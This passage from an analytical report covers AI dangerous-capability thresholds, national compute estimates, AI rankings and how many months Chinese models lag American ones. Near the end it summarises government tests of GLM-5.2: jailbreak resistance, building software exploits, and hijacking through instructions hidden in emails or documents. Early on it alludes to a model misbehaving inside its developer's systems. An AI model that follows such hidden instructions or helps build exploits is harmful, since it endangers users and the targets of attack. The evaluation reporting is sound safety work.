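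Restricting access reduces risk even if nobody can tell good users from bad ones. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack. Ten million users would include about 100 such people, while a random group of 1,000 would probably include none. The model's capability score would be the same in both cases.

Access overlaps with safeguards, since filters often determine which functions each user can access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that Astra's monitoring can also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Limits on customers do not address a model's misbehavior inside its developer's own systems. The Hugging Face incident involved no outside user. AISI expects that abilities now restricted may spread over time, so a risk that is low today can rise even if the original model does not change.

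### Thresholds for particular skills

Companies' safety frameworks partly reflect this by setting thresholds for specific dangerous abilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level in some area needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

A model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and develop working attacks without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

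OpenAI based Astra's Critical rating on combined evidence from more than one test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, but the company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 more recent flaws and had experts assess Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system.

The rating had practical consequences before it was final. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the Hugging Face incident, which concerns conduct, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical, which concerns a specific skill. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of its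 cyber abilities.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend on the kind of help a model can give. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Mythos 5.1 is much stronger in some of these abilities than in others. It scored 0.58 on a virology test with images, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities, partly as a precaution, but decided that it falls short of CB-2 because it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the help from Mythos 5.1 as equal to or lower than that from Mythos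 5, although Mythos 5.1 has a higher index score.

Thresholds like these measure danger more directly than a general score does, but they are less exact than they sound. Of the three chemists whose ratings Anthropic describes, two considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0 out of 4. With so few judges, one person's opinion matters a lot. Anthropic also makes the final decision about its own product. It allowed for some of this uncertainty by applying stricter biological safeguards to Mythos 5.1 than to its weaker models, even though it judged that the model hadn't reached CB-2.

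### Knowing when to look

Expert panels and long trials are too expensive to repeat for every model, so a general index can still help evaluators decide when to run them. Anthropic says it may skip some of the most laborious tests for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It also uses its index to watch for a sudden acceleration in AI research, alongside internal measures and its staff's experience with the models.

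Using the index to decide which models can skip tests is sensible, as long as the rule leaves a wide margin. Suppose Anthropic had released Mythos 5 after Opus 5 and had run the expensive cyber tests only on models that set a record on the index. Mythos 5 would have missed the record by about a point and skipped the tests, even though it was much better than Opus 5 at attacking software. If a dangerous skill can be 9 points ahead of the general score, as in the rough calculation for the Firefox test, evaluators should look closely at any model within at least 9 points of the frontier. At the ECI's recent pace, a model 9 points behind is about seven months behind.

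A margin doesn't help with conduct, safeguards or access. Events that could affect these, such as another round of training, a loosened filter, a wider release or the theft of the weights, should separately trigger a new review.

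## Compute totals and composite rankings as measures of national strength

People also often use compute totals and combined scores to compare countries. A country's total stock of AI chips is a proxy for national standing, which has at least five parts: building frontier models, owning chips, making chips, using AI across the economy, and being able to deny AI to others or cope when others deny it.

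Few countries are strong in all five. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, but no Taiwanese company trains a leading model. China has several strong developers but a weak chip industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, although the two countries' models are fairly close on benchmarks.

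The power to deny supply depends on which side could better manage without the other. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. This probably makes American threats to cut off supply more credible than Chinese ones, but the United States is exposed too, because Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan.

### Invention and diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that people pay too much attention to which country invents a technology or dominates a new industry. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, change work in almost every industry, and in his account the country that spreads them through its whole economy gains the most. Spreading them takes decades and depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant ones.

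In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American industry. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding credits the wider adoption of computers by American businesses. If he is right, the size of a country's largest chip cluster is a poor guide to its economic power in 2050, and the share of ordinary companies that use AI productively would be a better one.

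The evidence in Ding's book comes from three industrial revolutions, a small sample, and the countries also differed in many other ways. AI may also reward an early lead more than machine tools did. If AI systems speed up AI research, as METR thinks they are doing at Anthropic, the leader could get much further ahead before anyone's economy has time to adjust. Some kinds of power don't require diffusion. A government with the only model that can reliably break into foreign networks could use it even if no hospital or factory in the country had adopted AI.

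Chips also matter for diffusion, because every answer from a model takes computation. A country whose banks, hospitals and factories all use AI needs a lot of chips, at home or abroad. Ding's argument is therefore a reason to care more about the chips that serve users and less about the largest training cluster. The argument seems right about economic strength over decades, but it isn't much use for questions about cyberattacks or export bans.

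### How researchers count a country's chips

No country publishes a full register of its AI chips, so researchers estimate the totals. One way is to list known clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, found by searching company announcements, news and existing lists. Each system was on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. Such a list gives each system's location and owner, but it misses systems that nobody has announced.

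Sales figures are much more complete. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using financial reports and other evidence. The world total was above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. But it isn't always clear from sales which country a chip ends up in, and it can take time to install chips after delivery. Epoch AI now also uses customs records to estimate where chips go.

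Another clue is a data centre's electricity supply. Pilz and colleagues estimate peak power as

power = number of chips × power per chip × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers other hardware, such as ordinary processors and network switches. PUE is the ratio of a building's total power to the power its computers use, about 1.10 for AI data centres in 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so each one needs about 1,560 watts with both factors included, and 300 megawatts would support about 190,000 of them. This is close to the figures for xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. Estimating computing capacity from power also requires knowing the type of chip, because the performance per watt of leading systems improves about 1.34-fold a year. With chips three years newer, the same building could do about 2.4 times as much work.

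The oldest source is the Top500, a list of supercomputers that began in 1993. Owners submit their systems voluntarily, and Chinese owners stopped in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. The list ranks systems by how fast they solve equations using 64-bit numbers, whereas AI mostly uses 16-bit numbers or smaller. Microsoft's Eagle is about 27% faster than Japan's Fugaku on the Top500's test, but almost seven times faster in 8-bit arithmetic, which suits AI.

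### The country shares

In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, China had 15%, and the European Union had less than 5%. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's total, but Pilz and colleagues think the country shares are roughly right because they checked them against other data.

The comparison would be badly wrong if coverage differed much between countries. The American systems on the list can do 9.1 × 10^20 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and the Chinese ones 1.9 × 10^20, a ratio of 4.8. If the list included 20% of American capacity but only 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio would be 2.4. With the coverage reversed, it would be 9.6. Neither extreme is likely, but the list has had odd results before. China's share on the list was about 40% in early 2022, and Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether that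 was real. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

These caveats are easy to lose. *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the Japanese bank MUFG, says that the United States "controls" about 75% of global frontier AI compute. The researchers behind that figure had estimated which systems were located in the United States, using a list that covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity.

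In its newest estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and found that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. It is reassuring that such different methods give similar American shares. However, Pilz and colleagues warn that country shares may change dramatically as chips improve and production grows. They found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months.

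Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* starts from the fact that a smuggler has to divert each chip from a legitimate supply chain and then resell it. It estimates the total once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale, and the two ranges overlap substantially. Between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. If that total includes the smuggled chips, China had about 1.3 million others. These are China's approximate shares of a world total of 15 million:

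| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 million | 9% |
| 290,000 | 1.6 million | 11% |
| 660,000 | 2.0 million | 13% |
| 1.6 million | 2.9 million | 19% |

The world total is the same in each row because smuggled chips are already counted in their makers' sales. Under the highest estimate of smuggling, China's share is more than twice what it would be without smuggling, but still well below that of the United States.

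### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. This share is based on ownership, so it includes the companies' data centres abroad, unlike the 72% of compute located in the United States. It excludes chips owned by other American companies, such as xAI, so the total American-owned share must be above 71% and may well be higher than the share located in the United States.

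Companies own much more computing power than national governments do. Their share of the computing power that Pilz and colleagues recorded rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Most of what people call America's compute belongs to companies that rent much of it to customers, including foreign ones.

American export controls restrict the shipment of advanced chips to China but generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves both rented foreign chips and smuggled chips out of its estimates of Chinese ownership. The estimates may be good measures of what Chinese companies legally own, but they understate what Chinese developers can use.

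Counting chips by user is harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers, divided into research, training and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other companies. A country could therefore have a large total but few chips for training frontier models.

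Dror Poleg instead counts the compute used to train notable models and assigns it to the developer's country. When developers from several countries worked on a model, he divides its compute equally between them. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total. This measure is better suited to comparing model builders, but it includes only models with a compute estimate, and the newest closed models have no published totals.

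### Whose law applies

An American company that runs a data centre in Frankfurt must follow German law there but remains subject to American law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. If the chips come from Nvidia, the US government can also restrict the supply of replacements.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate these forms of control in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) by asking where the data centre is and where its operator and chip supplier come from. In the Frankfurt example, Germany has territorial control, but the operator and chip supplier are both American. Almost every country depends on foreign suppliers for its advanced chips, so few would count as fully sovereign. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) therefore treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to managed dependence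 on foreign providers.

Earlier work by the same three researchers grouped countries by what the chips on their territory can do. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes the groups as a "Compute North" with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South" with chips suited mainly to running existing models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. A country in the Compute South might still do well by Ding's standard if it used foreign models widely. The census behind these groups covers public clouds, so it leaves out private clusters such as Colossus.

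### How good the chips are

H100-equivalents are meant to make different chips comparable, but the conversion affects the result. Pilz and colleagues list 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of 7.7, although the paper's text describes the American total as "almost 9 times larger". Measured by 16-bit performance, as above, the ratio is 4.8.

The difference arises because the conversion uses the smallest number format that each chip supports, down to 8 bits, and an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Suppose an older chip does 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second and doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic. It is about half as fast as an H100 at 16-bit work, but the conversion counts it as a quarter of an H100. Chinese systems seem to contain more chips of this kind. The fairer ratio depends on how much AI work uses the smaller format.

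Both ratios use manufacturers' advertised speeds, which may not match how useful a system is for a large training run. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so slow connections between them can waste much of their speed. Individual sites also differ widely in capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

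### Malaysia

Malaysia is a hard case because foreign companies own many of its large data centres. Suppose an American company runs 50,000 Nvidia chips there and rents 30,000 of them to a Chinese developer:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Malaysia has all 50,000 |
| Who owns them? | An American company owns all 50,000 |
| Who uses them? | A Chinese developer uses 30,000 and other customers use 20,000 |
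| Who can restrict the supply of new ones? | The United States |
| Who controls the land, permits and electricity? | Malaysia |

Each of the three countries could claim at least some of these chips, and a careless total might count them more than once. The chips would help the Chinese developer train a model this year, but they would be little use to China in a serious dispute, because the United States could tighten its rules on renting. Malaysia would have some bargaining power over the company, but it couldn't train a national model on the chips without the company's agreement, so it would fall short of the standard in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), which requires a country to operate and control AI systems without relying too much on outsiders.

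Even the chips' location can be uncertain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics often disagree for other reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But if the chips were smuggled, anyone relying on Malaysia's records would count chips that are now in China as Malaysia's.

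### Stanford's ranking

A composite ranking combines many measures to avoid depending on any one. The best known for AI is probably the Global AI Vibrancy Tool from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes an edition with 36 countries and 42 indicators, grouped into eight pillars such as research, economy and infrastructure.

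Each indicator is first rescaled so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100:

rescaled value = 100 × (country − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and the overall score is the weighted average of the pillars. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the medians. Research has a weight of 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6 and education 2. Education's weight is low partly because the data cover only courses taught in English, so the weights reflect data quality as well as the importance of the subject.

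Multiplying an indicator's share of its pillar by the pillar's share of the index gives the most points it can contribute:

| Indicator | Maximum contribution to a score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supercomputer performance in the Top500 | 4.6 |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4 |
| Median internet speed | 3.7 |
| Number of notable models | 3.7 |
| Private investment in AI | 3.6 |
| AI patents granted | 3.3 |

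A country can therefore earn more points when its government publishes a strategy than when its developers produce the largest number of notable models. The compute indicator comes from the Top500 and shares its gaps, including the missing Chinese systems. The team wanted to include the share of businesses that use AI, but the surveys covered too few countries, so the ranking has no direct measure of diffusion, which Ding considers most important.

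In the ranking for 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17, the United Kingdom 27.21 and India 25.54. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives more recent scores of 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* gives the same American and Chinese scores, from a chart that Visual Capitalist made with Stanford's data.

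India rose from fourth place to third even though its score fell by about 4 points. The lower score doesn't mean that Indian AI declined, because *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) uses data through 2024 and a streamlined set of indicators. A country's score can also fall because the leader has moved further ahead.

### How an outlier compresses the scale

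In 2023, American AI companies received $67.22 billion of private investment and Chinese ones $7.76 billion, the second-highest total. The table adds three invented countries and shows how they would score under different methods:

| Private investment | Stanford's method | Without the United States | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, $67.22 billion | 100 | – | 100 |
| China, $7.76 billion | 11 | 100 | 67 |
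| Country C, $3.9 billion | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| Country D, $0.8 billion | 1 | 9 | 32 |
| Lowest country, $0.1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the United States included, every other country falls within the bottom 11 points. China's lead of nearly $4 billion over Country C then adds only about 0.2 points to its overall index score. A rise of about six points on the rescaled internet-speed indicator could add as much. Private investment officially has about the same weight as internet speed, but it may have far less influence on how any two countries other than the United States compare.

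The American figure is correct, and a ranking should probably show how large it is. But switching from an ordinary to a logarithmic scale raises China's score from 11 to 67. An ordinary scale makes sense if each extra billion dollars matters equally, and a logarithmic one if each doubling does.

### How one weight reverses the order

Suppose two countries have these scores on three of the tool's pillars, with the default weights in brackets:

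| | Research (10) | Economy (8) | Infrastructure (6) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70 | 30 | 50 | 51.7 |
| Country B | 40 | 60 | 55 | 50.4 |

Country A is ahead when the economy has a weight of 8, the two countries tie at 9, and B is ahead at 10, with an average of 51.2 to A's 50.0. Such a change is realistic because the team chose 8 partly to reflect the lack of indicators on adoption, and better data could justify a higher weight.

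Near ties like this are common in the real ranking. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates beat France for fifth place by 0.18 points, and only about 9 points separated third place from tenth. Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes in the weights can significantly affect the order of closely grouped countries. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* lets users choose their own weights, so they can see how much the order depends on them.

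The first place held by the United States is much more secure. The United States led China by 30 points in 2023 and led in each of the tool's three sub-indices, for innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement. Only a ranking that concentrated on particular indicators would put China first. China published the most AI papers in journals and at conferences and granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States.

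Dividing the score by population changes which country ranks first. Luxembourg leads with 46.84, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. A per-person score may help someone choose where to work or invest, but it is nearly useless for judging military or industrial power.

### Rankings that answer other questions

*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) covers nine AI indexes. Their names often sound alike, but they can measure different things. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, for example, measures how ready the governments of 193 countries are to use AI in public services. A country could score well with competent officials and good public data even if all its models came from abroad.

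The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index measures how ready the economies of 174 countries are to adopt AI, based on digital infrastructure, workers' skills, innovation and regulation. In the 2023 data, Singapore and Denmark scored slightly higher than the United States, although neither has a developer to rival OpenAI or Google. The index is closer to Ding's question than Stanford's ranking is, but it measures the conditions for diffusion, and a country that is ready to adopt AI may still adopt it slowly.

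Singapore could come first in one ranking and tenth in another without either being wrong. A newspaper that reports either result as "who is winning at AI" leaves out what the ranking was designed to measure.

### What a compute total can support

A compute total is most useful as an upper limit on how much training and serving of models a stock of chips can support. Suppose China has 2 million H100-equivalents and each runs at a third of an H100's rated 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Working together, they would complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about 18 days. The United States, with 72% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, would need about three days.

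In practice neither country could use all its chips this way, because the chips are spread across many sites and most are already in use for other work. A Chinese developer with 5% of the national total, or 100,000 chips, would need almost a year to finish the run. The total therefore shows that China has enough chips for a run of this size, but not whether any one company could assemble them. America's larger total is an advantage mainly because it can support more large training runs, more experiments and more users at the same time.

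A total for chips in China also sets an upper limit only on what developers can train with those chips. Chinese developers can exceed it by renting chips abroad. The total is more relevant to a crisis in which Washington cuts off foreign rentals, because China would then have to rely on the chips within its borders, including any smuggled ones.

Even a perfectly accurate compute total would leave out how well developers use their chips. Algorithms improve several-fold a year, so a developer with better methods can make up for a large shortage of compute. A total also doesn't measure how many companies use the resulting models or whether they benefit from them.

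## Measuring how many months one country's models are behind another's

People also compare countries by the models they produce. In spring 2026, three such comparisons seemed to contradict each other. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) said the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead. A few weeks later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI had found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

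All three figures can be correct, because they come from different tests and use different units.

### A lead of 2.7%

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, which rates models by users' votes. An AI-generated summary in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a rating of 1,503 in March 2026, 2.7% above Dola-Seed-2.0 from the Chinese company ByteDance. The Chinese model's rating must therefore have been about 1,464:

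(1,503 − 1,464) / 1,464 = 39 / 1,464 ≈ 2.7%

This percentage is meaningless because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the two models would have 503 and 464, and the gap would be 8.4%, even though the votes were the same.

The 39 points do mean something. With the usual formula for Elo ratings, the expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

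Users would therefore prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This lead is small, but it was even smaller a year earlier, in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was 0.4% (about 6 points) behind OpenAI's o1, which gives o1 a win rate of about 51%. Stanford's report called the gap closed, although it had grown by Stanford's own measure.

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". That figure presumably comes from Bloomberg Intelligence's LiveBench comparison, which uses test scores, so it doesn't belong in the same series as Stanford's 2.7%, which is based on votes.

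### A lag of eight months

CAISI estimates capability with item response theory, as Epoch AI does, but it uses results on individual tasks and gives every task the same slope. On its scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task:

| Model | CAISI score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

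GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. (In later reports, CAISI equates 400 points with a tenfold increase, which gives about 14.) On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time, and on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, about 60%.

This gap is much bigger than Arena's, and the kind of task probably explains much of the difference. If somebody on Arena asks for a polite email, both models will write a good one and the voter will choose by taste. CAISI's tasks have right answers, and many are hard enough that one model fails.

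To convert the gap into months, CAISI looked for an American model with similar results and chose GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. On DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of tests therefore changed the estimate by about six months.

### An average of seven months

Epoch AI calculates a lag for every day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese score on the ECI as of that day and finds the last day when the best American score was no higher. The lag is the time between the two dates. Scores within 1 point of each other count as equal.

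The lag grows by one day for every day without a better Chinese model, then drops when one comes out. It peaked at fourteen months in May 2024, when a Chinese model surpassed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. A lag measured on the day of a strong Chinese release will therefore usually be shorter than the average. V4 Pro's eight-month lag is slightly longer than Epoch AI's average, even though CAISI tested the model in the month it came out.

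### The same scores with two lags

The rule for ties seems like a technical detail, but it can halve the result. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025. In a table that Epoch AI published in 2026, it has an ECI of 146.5, the highest of any Chinese model at that date. These American models set successive records above that score:

| Model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 |
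| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |

If V3.2 has to match the American score exactly, the first American model ahead of it is o3, released in April, and the lag on 1 December is 7.5 months. If a gap of up to 1 point counts as a tie, V3.2 is level with both o3 and Grok 4. The first American model ahead of it is then GPT-5, released in August, and the lag is 3.8 months.

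Neither rule is clearly wrong. The 90% interval for V3.2 runs from 143.3 to 152.5, so a difference of 0.8 points is no evidence that o3 is better. But treating close scores as ties always favours the country that is behind.

New data can have the same effect. In Epoch AI's earlier table, with data to December 2025, the best Chinese score was 1.5 points below o3's, so the lag on 1 December would have been 7.5 months even with the tolerance. Later test results moved the scores by a point or two, which halved the lag.

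### Looking back and looking forward

These lags all measure how long ago the frontier was where the trailing country is now. Estimating how long that country will take to reach today's frontier requires a forecast. The two figures differ if one country is improving faster than the other.

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculates both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. The starting point is a provisional ECI of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2):

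| Method | Lag |
|---|---|
| Back to the nearest stronger American model, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |
| Back to the nearest weaker American model, GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.3 months |
| Back, using a line fitted to each country's best models | 6.1 months |
| Forward, until the Chinese line reaches Claude Mythos Preview | 11 months |

Matching single models makes the measured gap depend on when companies happened to release them. Fitted lines avoid this, but they can hide a real change. If Kimi K3 is the start of faster Chinese progress, the line overstates how far behind it is.

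The forward estimate is the least certain. It assumes that Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would score 161 and that the Chinese trend will continue until March 2027. Its 90% interval is about 9 to 14 months, and using only Moonshot's trend would reduce the central estimate to 8.6 months.

The estimated gap depends as much on the index as on the method. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 finds Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind by matching single models, and 2.9 months behind with fitted lines. Agent tasks and short coding tasks make up 58% of that index, so scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. Google is already behind the Chinese developers on the same index, so a national lead can belong to just one or two companies.

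All these figures are based only on public releases. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from that date would lengthen the forward lag from 11 months to about 12. Chinese developers may also have stronger models than they have released, but outsiders know even less about those.

### Tests that outsiders can't run

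CAISI evaluated V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software, science, maths and abstract reasoning. It added older tests to estimate the scores, for a total of 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave each area equal weight. It committed to the set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also ran V4 Pro on its own servers and checked the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

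The gap between the models varies enormously from test to test:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
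| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Three maths competitions | 96–100% | 96–97% | 0–3 |

PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public. They have the second and third widest gaps, so the lag would probably be shorter without them. The widest gap is on CTF-Archive, which CAISI later described as public, although V4 Pro's score there is an estimate from a subset of the challenges. *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), on the Russian website takoekino.pro, is therefore only partly right to complain that nobody can reproduce CAISI's result and that the gap is widest on the two closed tests. It gives CTF-Archive as an example of a closed test.

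There is still a good case for using closed tests, because developers can train models on public questions or very similar ones, sometimes without meaning to. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models, which include most of China's best, tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks. Only one of the two closed tests, PortBench, is CAISI's own. The ARC-AGI-2 questions belong to ARC Prize, and the gap on them is about the same.

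The reason the gaps are so uneven is less clear. DeepSeek may have trained for the public tests, or those tests may be too easy to separate the models. GPT-5.5 scored 96% or more on four of the six tests with small gaps, which left almost no room for a lead to show. The wide gap on CTF-Archive, which is public but hard, suggests that difficulty explains at least some of the pattern. Either way, near-equal scores on easy tests are weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

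CAISI could answer part of the criticism by publishing PortBench tasks once it has replaced them. Until then, people have to trust an agency of one of the two competing governments.

### A wider gap with the same lag

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening while Artificial Analysis's index shows it staying fairly constant, and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

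A widening gap in points may mean that a country's lag in months has grown, but the lag could also be constant. The ECI frontier sped up in 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. If China had stayed exactly seven months behind, its gap would have grown from about 5 points to about 9.

This doesn't explain why Artificial Analysis's index shows a constant gap. That index uses different tests and takes an average that can't go above 100, so there is no reason to expect its gap to change as CAISI's does.

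### GLM-5.2 and its safeguards

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. GLM-5.2 was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. In cybersecurity it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag there was about four months.

China's measured overall lag has shrunk from eight months to six since April, but this may be due as much to the choice of tests as to the model. On the seven tests of software, science and maths given to both models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about 2 points of each other. The results for GLM-5.2 also include no test of abstract reasoning, the area in which V4 Pro had one of its widest gaps.

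CAISI reports safeguards separately from capability. It found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when testers used a well-known jailbreak. But the model refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

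CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. CAISI's software developed other attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

A six-month lag in capability doesn't imply a six-month lag in safety, because safeguards depend on the developer's decisions. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers can also remove its refusals, so even good results on safety tests would be weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it.

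### Kimi K3 and later models

Kimi K3 shows how much a model's position can vary between benchmarks. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, it was the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. In Moonshot's own results, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that the 35 include no tests of cybersecurity, biology or long documents, and little serious maths. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

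The British and American institutes tested its cyber skills together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the strongest American models:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | step 11 | step 17 | step 28.5 |
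| Browser flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

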